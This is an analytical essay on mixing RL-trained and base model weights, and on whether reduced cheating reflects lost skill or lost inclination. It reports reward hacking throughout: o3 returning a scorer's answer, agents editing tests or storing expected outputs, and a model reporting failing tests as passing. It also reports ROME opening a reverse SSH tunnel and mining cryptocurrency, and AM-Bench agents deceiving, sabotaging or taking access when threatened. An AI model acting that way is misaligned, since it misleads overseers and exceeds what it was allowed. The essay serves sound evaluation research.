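# Telling lost capability from lost disposition when RL-trained weights are mixed with base weights

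## Mixing RL-trained weights with base weights, and why less misbehavior is ambiguous

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on examples of good answers, so that it can hold a conversation or call a tool in the right format. Many developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practices tasks and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely.

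Averaging the weights of two models with the same architecture produces a third model that can be run like the others. If one of the two was trained from the other with RL, the average keeps only part of the change that RL made to the weights. If this mixed model cheats on its tasks less often than the RL-trained model, it may be less inclined to cheat or worse at cheating. Either change can produce the same drop in the number of incidents.

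### What RL on outcomes teaches a model

In outcome-based RL, the model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Nobody shows the model how to do the task. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of reward for competitive programming. The reward was 1 if the submitted program passed every test whose input was shorter than a set length, and 0 otherwise. A program that passes those tests but would time out on longer inputs still earns 1, so training reinforces it even though the problem called for an efficient solution.

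Reward hacking means passing a task's check while violating its intent. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a clear case. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics chip, which a scorer would compare with a known correct answer. o3 instead wrote code that found the scorer's already computed answer in the running program and returned it. The code also disabled the synchronization that the timing relied on, so the routine appeared to finish almost instantly. When METR then asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten. METR's explanation is that RL reinforces strategies that earn reward, and hacking earns reward. Newer models still do this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a June 2026 audit by the software company Cursor of 731 coding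 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. An auditor model judged that for 63% of the successful fixes, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

Power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or influence beyond what the task needs, or resisting correction. The term describes behavior, whether or not the agent has anything like a motive. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an instance from the RL training of ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. Firewall alerts led the engineers to episodes in which the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the system that gives an outside machine a way in. The agent had also used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks.

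### Averaging the weights

Call the weights before the RL training θ_base and the weights after it θ_RL, and the two models the base model and the RL model. The diluted model then has the weights

θ(λ) = (1−λ)·θ_base + λ·θ_RL

where the mixing coefficient λ is the RL model's share. At λ = 0 the formula returns the base model and at λ = 1 the RL model. A weight that stands at 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the RL model becomes 0.23 at λ = 0.3.

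The same formula can also be written as θ(λ) = θ_base + λ·(θ_RL − θ_base). The difference in brackets is a task vector, the change that a stretch of training made to the weights. *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rearrangement to show that mixing two models is a special case of task arithmetic, which means adding and scaling task vectors. Dilution keeps the direction of the change that RL made but shrinks the change to every weight by the same factor, whether or not it contributes to cheating.

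A network's output depends on its weights in a highly nonlinear way, so mixing the weights of two networks need not produce a working model. The midpoint between two networks trained from different random starts is usually useless. Mixing works much better when the models share a starting point. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, describe this pattern, called linear mode connectivity, as an empirical observation: models on the straight line between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights also perform well. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, apply the idea to the line between a fine-tuned model and its own starting point, which is the line that matters for dilution. They say they have no formal theory of why some mixtures outperform both of the models they combine. Linear mode connectivity concerns performance, so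 it doesn't guarantee that a habit such as cheating fades evenly along the line, or at the same pace as skill.

The practice is older than language models. Utans averaged the weights of neural networks in 1996. Izmailov and colleagues (2018) averaged checkpoints from a single training run and got models that generalized better, and in 2022 the "model soups" of Wortsman and colleagues averaged several fine-tuned versions of one model. A related method, WiSE-FT, mixed a fine-tuned model with the model it started from to make it more robust on unfamiliar data. Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors at about the same time. Lin and colleagues (2024) averaged weights from before and after RL from human feedback (RLHF) to recover abilities lost during RLHF. In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. WARP made merging part of training. It runs RL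 several times from one SFT model, merges the results, moves the merged model part of the way back toward its starting weights, and begins the next round from there.

### Why dilute, and what a lower rate leaves open

RL can make a model much better at useful work, but it may also add unwanted habits, such as chasing the score by any available means or acquiring extra access. If these habits fade faster than the skill as λ drops, some intermediate value of λ gives a model that is still useful but misbehaves less. Finding that value requires no further training, only tests at different values of λ.

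There is some reason to hope for this. Ramé and colleagues note that models can learn to exploit loopholes in a reward when they move far from their starting point. Developers therefore often penalize that distance during RL, and dilution shortens it afterwards. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats hacking as a drift in the direction of the weight updates, which rotates sharply in runs that hack and stays steady in clean ones. That evidence comes from observing training and involves no mixed weights. It also gives a reason to doubt dilution, because if hacking has its own direction, the natural remedy is to remove that direction, whereas dilution shrinks the directions that carry skill just as much.

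The closest evidence from mixed weights comes from Zheng and colleagues, who mixed the weights of two RL models, one trained on lax tests and the other on strict tests. Changing the mix shifted the share of programs that ran out of time or memory, while the overall solve rate stayed nearly flat. But both models were trained from the same SFT model and differed only in the strictness of the tests. Zheng and colleagues insist that unless the two models differ along one interpretable axis, it is hard to say what caused a change in behavior. A base model and its RL model do not meet this condition. RL may have changed the model's programming skill, persistence and willingness to cheat all at once, and using λ to mix in base weights reduces all of these changes together.

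So a lower rate of misbehavior at low λ fits a changed inclination, a loss of skill, or some of each. Consider what o3's trick demanded. The model had to search a running program, recognize the scorer's answer in memory, and switch off the synchronization without crashing anything. A diluted model might start on the same plan and fail at the second step. METR found that many attempts at hacking failed even with the full-strength models it tested. An evaluator who counts only successful hacks will record the diluted model's failure as an improvement. Counting attempts helps, though not completely, since a model too weak to notice the loophole never makes an attempt. (Lost skill can also push the rate up, if the ability to solve tasks honestly goes first.)

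The difference between lost skill and a changed inclination matters because lost skill is easy to restore. If a diluted model attempts an exploit at every chance and succeeds once in a hundred tries, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Better tools could raise the chance of success as much as more tries do. For example, a debugger that displays the program's memory would handle the hardest part of o3's trick. A short round of ordinary programming practice, with no cheating involved, could help as much. More RL on exploitable tasks might well bring back the inclination too, but that would probably take training that favors the misbehavior, while skill can return with any training that builds it. A developer who mistakes lost skill for a changed inclination has released a model that is still inclined to misbehave and only temporarily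 less able to do so.

### Capability, disposition, opportunity

A model's capability is what it can do when it is trying. This definition follows *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, in which Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They identify the model with the function its weights and architecture compute, and treat prompts, sampling settings and surrounding software as background conditions. On that view, every value of λ gives a different model, and the prompt that suits one may not suit another. A single poor score under one prompt is therefore weak evidence about capability.

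Evaluators usually estimate a model's capability by the best performance they can draw out of it, a process called elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the example elicitation measures in the EU's code of practice for AI, including more computing time per answer, better tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning.

Disposition, which many papers call "propensity", is how likely a model is to choose a behavior that it is able to carry out. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, describe capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. The definition specifies "able to carry out" because a model that fails a hard scenario can look restrained when it only lacks the ability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't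 All You Need*, criticize existing propensity tests for often confusing capability and propensity when the test situations vary in difficulty.

The difficulty of telling lost capability from lost disposition may depend on the behavior. *Thinking about propensity evaluations*, a forum post from early 2024, sorts propensities by how much they depend on capability and places power-seeking in the low group, though it calls the sorting largely speculative. That placement looks wrong for agents, since opening a reverse tunnel takes skill, and a less capable agent with ROME's tendencies might not have set off any alarms.

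An opportunity is a situation that offers a way to misbehave. It is usable if the model being tested could carry out the misbehavior, so the same coding task can be a usable opportunity for the RL model but not for the diluted one. The choice rate is the share of usable opportunities in which the model misbehaves. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, similarly advises that every option in a propensity test should be within the model's capabilities.

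On one of METR's tasks, models often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist, and METR decided to count this as reward hacking. Under the definition used here, the models had no opportunity, because there was no file to read. The attempts are still evidence about disposition, so it would be useful to log them separately.

### Which model stands at λ = 0

"Base model" can mean several things, and the choice of base can lower misbehavior for reasons unrelated to the model's inclination to misbehave. A raw pretrained model has had no training in following instructions. Hu and colleagues used such models as the base for their mixtures, and on IFEval, a test of explicit instructions such as length limits, raw Gemma-3-12B scored 19%, compared with 77% for its instruction-tuned version. In an agent task, a mixture close to the raw model must produce a tool call in the exact format before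 it can open a file, and must open the file before it can tamper with the tests inside. If the first call is malformed, the log contains no misbehavior because the model never reached a situation in which it could misbehave.

An SFT model is a better starting point, but it may need preparation. For their tool-use experiments, Zheng and colleagues used two rounds of rejection sampling (generating many attempts and training on the good ones) to teach their 32-billion-parameter SFT model the tool-call format before RL.

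A starting model that has already been through RL causes the opposite problem. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies reward hacking without mixing weights. It uses two older instruct models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, because RL has since become a standard part of training, and earlier RL could interact with the hacking or mask it. When weights are mixed, a base model that has already had RL may already have some of the misbehavior, in which case even λ = 0 would not remove it.

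The cleanest choice is the exact checkpoint from which the RL in question began, as long as that checkpoint can handle the task format. Work on mixing has used a variety of endpoints:

| Study | Model at λ = 0 | Model at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ramé and colleagues | SFT model (Gemma 7B) | merged RLHF models trained from it |
| Hu and colleagues | raw pretrained model | official instruct version, after all post-training |
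| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking, a separately post-trained sibling |
| Zheng and colleagues | RL model trained on lax tests | RL model trained on strict tests |

Of the four papers, only WARP interpolates between a pre-RL checkpoint and the model RL produced from it, and it plots reward against distance from that checkpoint. None of the four measures how cheating on a checker changes between a pre-RL model and its RL-trained successor, so their findings apply to diluted RL models only by analogy.

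## How losing competence can lower or raise misbehavior

A reward hack has to clear several hurdles before it shows up in a count of incidents. The task must offer an exploit, and the model must notice it, choose it and make it work. Multiplying the shares that clear each hurdle gives the misbehavior rate, m:

m = a·n·c·e

Here a is the share of tasks that offer an exploit, n is the probability that the model notices an available exploit, c is the probability that it chooses an exploit it has noticed, and e is the probability that it successfully carries out an exploit it has chosen. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having occurred, so the formula holds exactly whether or not the steps are independent.

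Only c describes disposition. It equals the choice rate if exploits the model overlooks count as unusable and the model is as willing to try exploits it would botch as ones it would pull off. Evaluators can isolate c with ratios that exclude tasks where the model had no real chance to misbehave.

### What dilution could do to each step

The evaluator decides which tasks contain an exploit, but the weights can still affect a in long tasks, where the agent may have to do some of the work before it can reach the exploit. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, 99 of 178 judged runs by Kimi K2.5 never produced any experimental results. The hacking rate among the other 79 was 46.8%. If none of the 99 stalled runs counted as a hack, the rate over all 178 would be about 21%. A diluted model that stalls more often than the RL model would appear to hack less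 for the same reason.

To notice an exploit, a model usually has to work out what the checker does and doesn't test. Dilution could weaken its ability to do this, which would lower n. Dilution could also lower c, the effect developers hope for, if RL increased the model's tendency to cheat.

Execution suffers most when an exploit takes many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if a model succeeds at each step with probability p and never repairs its mistakes, it completes t steps with probability p^t. At p = 0.99 a 20-step exploit works 82% of the time, and at p = 0.95 only 36%. They tested execution on its own by giving models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and telling them which words' numbers to add to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in one comparison, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within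 15 turns its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50%. Mistakes also led to more mistakes, so p^t can overestimate the success rate of a long exploit.

On this task, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps when it answered without reasoning first, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100. RL is a common way to train such reasoning, so a diluted model that reasons less carefully could lose its longest exploits early in the dilution.

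Some invented numbers show how these losses combine. Suppose every task offers an exploit, so a = 1. The RL model detects half of the exploits, attempts 40% of those it detects, and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, so its misbehavior rate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18%. The diluted model detects 20% of the exploits, also attempts 40% of those, and succeeds half the time, so its rate is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4%. Misbehavior falls by more than three quarters although c is 40% for both models. Even the attempt rate falls, from 20% to 8%.

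### When exploits are harder to find or use

A drop like that can happen without any change to the weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play the word-guessing game Wordle with access to a file system that contained the answer, hidden at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level the prompt gave the file's location, and at the hardest the file was encrypted and buried in a crowded directory tree. Across 30 runs per model at each level, models read the file less often the harder it was to find. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read it in every run at the easiest level and never at any other level.

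I don't think this result is a pure loss of n with c held fixed.

The file was one level up, in the model's home directory, where a single listing command would have revealed it. Both models could surely run that command. Perhaps they took the stated location as permission, or perhaps they don't look around during a game. A low n can reflect a lack of skill, but it can also reflect a habit of not searching, which is arguably part of disposition.

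RL can teach a model a harder exploit if training runs long enough. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on math problems whose prompts leaked the answer. In the easiest version, the prompt stated the answer. In the others, the model had to compute it in one, two or three steps, so that 12 might appear as 3×3+3. With the plain answer, the reward came close to its maximum within a few training steps. Each added step of computation delayed this further, but all four runs ended with a reward near 1.

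The extra computation made the hint harder to use but not much harder to spot, so the experiment is more relevant to e than to n. It also measured how fast a model learns an exploit, and it didn't use mixed weights. Still, it suggests that if a developer resumes RL on a diluted model with the same loophole in place, the difficulty of the exploit may only delay its return. A 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the model's reasoning caught hacks that used the harder hints more easily than plain copying, because the model had to write the computation out. A diluted model that needs to spell out its exploits could be caught more often for the same reason, even if it cheats no more than before.

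Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, come closer to measuring n. They trained models with RL on programming problems whose test program had three known holes. One hole let a model return an object that tests as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. At each checkpoint they showed the model a fixed set of finished hacks and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited checker would accept it, and by what mechanism. At the end of training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave clear answers to all three questions for only 10% of the hacks, and it hacked 8% of the time. The figures were 62% and 48% for a 7-billion model, and 78% and 65% for a 14-billion one. Explaining a hack on request is easier than spotting a loophole unprompted, so the rates of clear answers probably overstate n.

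The same experiment shows that training can change behavior without removing this understanding. Partway through RL on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward based on the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, while the share of hacks that the model could explain stayed near 73%. When they restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. In the formula, c fell sharply while the knowledge behind n remained. Dilution could instead reduce that knowledge and leave c unchanged, and a count of hacks alone would not distinguish the two cases.

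### When the honest path gets harder

Lost competence can also push misbehavior up, because a model that cannot solve a task honestly has more reason to cheat. A simple way to express this is to suppose that the model cheats only where the honest path fails:

c = d·(1−s)

Here s is the chance that honest work succeeds, and d is the underlying inclination, the chance that the model cheats once honest work has failed. The choice rate c depends partly on competence, so even a perfect measurement of c would not show whether the inclination had changed.

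In another illustration with invented numbers, the RL model has d = 0.5 and s = 0.8, so c = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Dilution halves both, to d = 0.25 and s = 0.4, so c = 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The choice rate rises by half even though the inclination is halved. With d halved, c rises whenever honest success drops below 60%.

Both effects can operate at once. Multiplying these choice rates by the noticing and execution rates from the earlier illustration gives an incident rate of 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 4.5% for the RL model and 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 1.5% for the diluted model. Incidents fall by two thirds even though the choice rate rises from 10% to 15%.

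Whether losing competence lowers or raises misbehavior probably depends on how long the exploit is relative to the honest solution. Suppose the honest solution takes 50 steps and the exploit takes five. If accuracy per step drops from 99% to 97%, the honest success rate falls from 61% to 22%, while the exploit's falls only from 95% to 86%. A short exploit, such as reading an answer file, would then become more attractive and stay easy. The model could lose the ability to carry out an elaborate exploit, like o3's search through a running program, before it loses the ability to solve the task honestly.

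Experiments that make tasks harder for a fixed model support the idea that failure encourages cheating. Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of three games by cutting the number of Wordle guesses from six to two, raising the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and scrambling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Five models each played ten games at every level, and cheating rose with difficulty in most combinations of model and game. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also supports the idea, finding that none of its 13 models had a lower exploit rate on variants that took more work to solve honestly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on twenty tasks and found that more models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks. None of these studies diluted a model. A harder task lowers s but leaves the model's skills intact, whereas dilution may lower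 s, n and e together.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, studied what happens inside a model between failing and cheating. They had models write stories about everyday tasks that went either well or badly, with no cheating in any of them. They used the difference in average activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) between the two sets of stories as a "going badly" signal. They then tracked this signal in coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, where contradictory tests make an honest solution impossible and editing the tests counts as cheating.

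In Qwen3.6-27B, the signal rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations during the ten turns before a cheat, while in runs without cheating it rose by only 0.2%. After the cheat, it fell almost to the level of runs on solvable tasks. However, there was no threshold that triggered cheating, since 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also changed the signal directly. On a task where Qwen cheated 97% of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of the signal cut cheating to 39% and changed general benchmark scores little. The model still recognized that the tests were impossible but kept submitting honest fixes for longer. On another task, adding the signal raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

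Doubling the amount subtracted ended the cheating, but because the model had stopped registering the failures that would have led it to cheat. In 13 of 20 runs, it reported failing tests as passing. It still solved the solvable version of the same task in 20 of 20 runs, so that check did not reveal the damage. This seriously complicates the formula c = d·(1−s), which assumes that a model can detect when honest work has failed. If dilution weakened that ability, cheating could fall because the model wrongly treated its work as finished.

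The evidence from the other two models is weaker. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was just as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Subtracting it reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, the signal rose less before cheating on ImpossibleBench, and changing it could raise or lower cheating. On business tasks where Gemma could copy a competitor's work, changing the signal had no effect, perhaps because the instructions didn't make clear whether copying was allowed. The changes that affected cheating in Qwen were also about ten times larger than the signal's natural rise before a cheat. So the signal probably explains only part of ordinary cheating, and whether dilution would strengthen it is untested.

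### Errors that look like exploits

A weaker model can also appear to cheat more because it makes more mistakes. This problem arises in *SpecBench*, where Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming projects, each with a specification and a set of visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combined the same features without adding requirements. In a database project, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test required both in one query. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests the reward hacking gap.

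Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was larger. The gap also grew with project size. Its 90th percentile rose about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only a modest part of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Some gaps between visible and hidden test scores came from blatant exploits. On a project to build a C compiler, an agent stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

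But Zhao and colleagues found that such exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written each feature separately and failed to make them work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, with no sign of deliberate cheating. Weaker models had more of these failures, so SpecBench is weak evidence that weaker models choose to cheat more. A diluted model could show a larger gap than the RL model just because it is a worse programmer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, and there is even more reason not to pool hacks with mistakes.

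Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, constructed cases in which hacking and failing produce the same visible score. An agent had to reconcile six orders with their delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders marked complete. In one scripted run, the agent worked through all six orders but got three wrong. In another, it handled three correctly but marked all six complete. In a third, it handled three and removed the rest from the list. Every run had a visible score of 100% and true progress of 50%.

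Kezendirane separated them by undoing the suspected manipulation in the final state and recomputing the score. Restoring the removed orders, or clearing the unsupported completion marks, cut the score to 50%. The agent that had made honest mistakes still scored 100%, because there was no manipulation to undo.

A monitor that cannot tell honest failures from exploits could badly distort a comparison between a diluted model and its RL model. On 60 unscripted runs by a Llama 3.1 8B agent, a monitor of the same size caught 13 of 14 attempted exploits with one prompt but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another prompt, it raised no false alarms but caught only four exploits. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did better, catching nine exploits and flagging one honest failure, though 14 exploits are too few for a precise estimate. If a diluted model has more honest failures, a monitor prone to false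 alarms will report more cheating even when the number of exploits has not changed.

Undoing the manipulation shows whether it raised the score, but a confused agent can raise its score by accident. Kezendirane acknowledges that the labels cannot separate a deliberate shortcut from confusion. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs evidence about what the model understood. Beigi and colleagues give an example in which a model's reasoning about the same exploit changes during training. At step 40, the model presented an object that compares equal to anything as a valid solution. By step 140, it acknowledged that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests anyway. Across their fixed set of hacks, the share that the model defended as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200.

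Diluting a model with base weights doesn't restore an earlier checkpoint, so the model won't necessarily return to using the exploit without seeing what is wrong with it. But if it still used the exploit and could no longer see the problem, its disposition would be hard to judge from the code alone. Asking the model, as METR did with o3, helps if the model can assess its own work.

Repeated misbehavior is also harder to put down to accident. In Roth and colleagues' longer Wordle runs, models that had read the hidden answer once almost always read it again in later games. A single file access is much weaker evidence because, as Roth and colleagues note, an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and a less capable one may trigger a bug accidentally. *Coding or Cheating?* likewise concludes that one group of flagged actions, which appeared for every model on one task, was better understood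 as ordinary engineering.

### Power-seeking

The same decomposition applies to power-seeking if a is the share of situations in which an agent could gain unneeded resources, access or influence. Noticing such an opportunity can require planning. For example, a password in a configuration file is useful only to an agent that connects it with something it might do later. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an agent able to plan should recognize the value of seeking power, even if it doesn't pursue its goals perfectly rationally. Carrying out the plan can also require persistence. An agent that gave up after the first error message would not have opened ROME's reverse tunnel. Dilution could therefore reduce power-seeking sharply by weakening n and e.

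Failure can also increase misbehavior, because an agent that cannot finish its work with the access it has may look for more. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related kind of pressure in 35 simulated workplace scenarios. Each combined a threat to something useful to the agent, such as its continued operation or its access to data, with an opportunity to misbehave.

Control versions removed the threat, the opportunity or both. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of responses when the threat and the opportunity were both present, and in 34.5% when only the opportunity was. These rates include deception, sabotage and gaining unauthorized access, so they don't measure power-seeking alone.

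Smaller models in the GPT-5.4 family misbehaved more. The rate was 12.5% for the full-size model, 14.3% for mini and 18.5% for nano. This is only weak evidence against the idea that power-seeking needs skill, largely because the test required so little. The assigned tasks were trivially easy, and the models came across the threat and the opportunity while doing them, in emails for example, so even a weak model had little to find or build. The three models may also differ in their safety training, which makes them a poor substitute for a single model mixed with base weights in three different proportions.

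AM-Bench also scored the models' reasoning separately from their actions, based on whether the agent showed awareness of the threat, of the opportunity, and that taking it would be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed full awareness and gave a justification in 99.8% of responses, and it almost never misbehaved. In the formula, its n was high and its c was close to zero. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of responses but met the same standard in only 30%, so at least 24% of its responses combined misbehavior with incomplete reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such cases may reflect a gap in capability or reasoning that does not reveal what drove the action. A diluted agent could likewise take access it should not have because it failed to recognize a boundary.

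Comparisons across models cannot show which effect is stronger. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found almost no correlation between how well models ran a simulated business and how often their messages to other agents were misaligned (ρ = −0.07). Competence may not matter in that setting, or its opposing effects may cancel out. For power-seeking, the effect of losing competence probably depends largely on what the agent has to do to gain access. Dilution may stop an agent from building a tunnel out of its training environment but not from using an administrator's password that arrives in its inbox.

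## What happens to competence and behavior as the weights are mixed

A drop in misbehavior at some value of λ is easier to interpret if the evaluator knows how much skill the model has lost by that point. Skill doesn't fade in proportion to λ. When researchers mix a reasoning model with one that answers directly, the mixed model changes little over wide ranges of λ and a great deal within a narrow one. Average scores can also exaggerate the loss, because a model may become less reliable at a task it can still do.

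### Reasoning appears in a jump

Wu and colleagues mixed the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B, with Instruct at λ = 0 and Thinking at λ = 1. The Instruct model answers directly, while the Thinking model first writes a long chain of reasoning and ends it with a special marker. Because neither model is the other's base, the results apply only by analogy to diluting RL-trained weights with base weights.

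Their hardest test was AIME'25, a set of 30 problems from a competition for strong high-school students. The models attempted each problem 64 times. In the table below, mean@64 is the average score over those attempts, and pass@64 is the share of problems the model solved at least once. On IFEval, which tests explicit instructions, the models attempted each prompt eight times.

| λ | AIME'25 mean@64 | AIME'25 pass@64 | AIME'25 answers with the end-of-thinking marker | IFEval mean@8 | IFEval tokens per answer |
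|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6 | 76.7 | 0% | 83.5 | 1,174 |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 86.7 | 0% | 79.7 | 4,933 |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 90.0 | 1.4% | 70.2 | 6,492 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 90.0 | 59.6% | 68.8 | 2,932 |
| 0.6 | 71.0 | 90.0 | 100% | 85.9 | 1,445 |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 93.3 | 99.9% | 86.9 | 1,556 |
| 1 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 99.9% | 86.6 | 2,091 |

Wu and colleagues divide the path into three stages. Below λ = 0.4, the mixture solves more of the AIME problems at least once, but it almost never produces the marker and its average score rises slowly. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marker goes from nearly absent to always present, and the average score jumps from 55.8 to 71.0 while pass@64 stays at 90.0. Above 0.6, the AIME answers keep getting longer and the gains shrink. The mixture at λ = 0.8 matches the Thinking model's average score with 23% fewer tokens.

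Dilution moves the model back along this path. Lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the average score by 15 points, yet at both values the model solves 27 of the 30 problems at least once. Its average success rate per attempt on the problems it can solve falls from 79% to 62%. Anyone who can run the model several times and check the answers would hardly notice the loss. The same could happen with an exploit. An evaluator who gave the diluted model one try per task would see fewer successes, although the model could still carry out the exploit. Some skill does disappear at lower λ. At λ = 0, pass@64 is 76.7%, so the model solves four fewer problems even with 64 attempts.

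Part of the jump in explicit thinking is a change in format. Wu and colleagues count an answer as thinking if it contains the end-of-thinking marker, so they can miss reasoning that ends without one. In one of their sample answers, the λ = 0.4 mixture was told to choose one of three phrases. It reasoned at length, much as the Thinking model did, but then wrote the marker that opens a tool call instead of the end-of-thinking marker. Such unclosed reasoning may also help explain the dip on IFEval, where answers at λ = 0.4 were more than five times as long as the Instruct model's. Wu and colleagues attribute the dip to prompts that limit answer length, and unclosed reasoning would break those limits.

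The location of the jump depends on the model. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B pair, Wu and colleagues place the middle stage between λ = 0.5 and 0.8. *The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied the same two pairs and found the sharpest rise in accuracy and answer length between about 0.6 and 0.7. The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In the 4B results above, the average climbs another 9.5 points after the marker reaches 100%, so the format of reasoning appears before the full skill.

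None of the averaged models broke down, although Lan and colleagues had expected problems because the weights differed so much. The difference between the two 4B models is 7.9% of the size of the Instruct weights, and for the 30B models it is 3.8%, compared with about 0.6% for two earlier merges that had worked well. When Lan and colleagues instead deleted half of the weight differences at random and scaled up the rest to compensate, the models lost nearly all ability to use language. Shrinking every difference by the same factor, as dilution does, seems far safer than removing some of them.

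They then tested λ from 0.60 to 0.70 in steps of 0.01, repeating each test 20 times. With the 30B models, most of the gain on AIME'24 came between λ = 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder AIME'25 it came between 0.61 and 0.65, and on HMMT'25, the hardest of the three, clear improvement began only around 0.69. If exploits follow the same pattern, lowering λ would remove the hardest ones first. Misbehavior could then disappear from a test suite of difficult exploits at a λ where the model can still carry out easy ones. A sweep that tests only λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 would miss these differences.

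Lan and colleagues suggest that mixing works like picking a checkpoint from partway through the training that would turn the direct model into the thinking one. That would explain the jumps and why harder skills appear later. But they have no mathematical argument for this, and they note that the actual models were trained differently. Their suggestion is therefore a weak basis for treating a diluted model as an earlier stage of its own RL run.

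A third study of the Instruct-to-Thinking path shows that a habit can fade at different rates on different tasks. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Qwen3-4B mixtures produced explicit thinking on five sets of math problems. With the same weights (λ = 0.5), the rate was 83% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only 50% on AIME'24 and 54% on AIME'25. A single rate for a behavior in a mixed model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks were used to measure it.

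Yang and colleagues describe the path as smooth, and on the Qwen3-4B pair average accuracy rises steadily, from 78.4% at λ = 0 to 89.9% at 0.7. Their other pair is closer to the situation in dilution, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it is mixed with, although that training was supervised, on another model's reasoning, and involved no RL. The middle of this path is less smooth. On AIME'24, moving from λ = 0.3 to 0.5 raised the average answer length from 3,459 tokens to 15,330, while accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20%. At λ = 0.7, the mixture's answers were longer than the full reasoning model's, and it solved fewer problems.

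### Agents that think until they run out of room

Long answers do more damage when the model has to act. In *M2A*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a coding agent by adding the weight changes of a math reasoning model. They had trained the agent from Qwen3-8B-Base on 30,000 examples of agent work, and the reasoning model was DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B. Both models were trained with supervised learning. They tested the merged model on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent must fix by exploring and editing a code repository.

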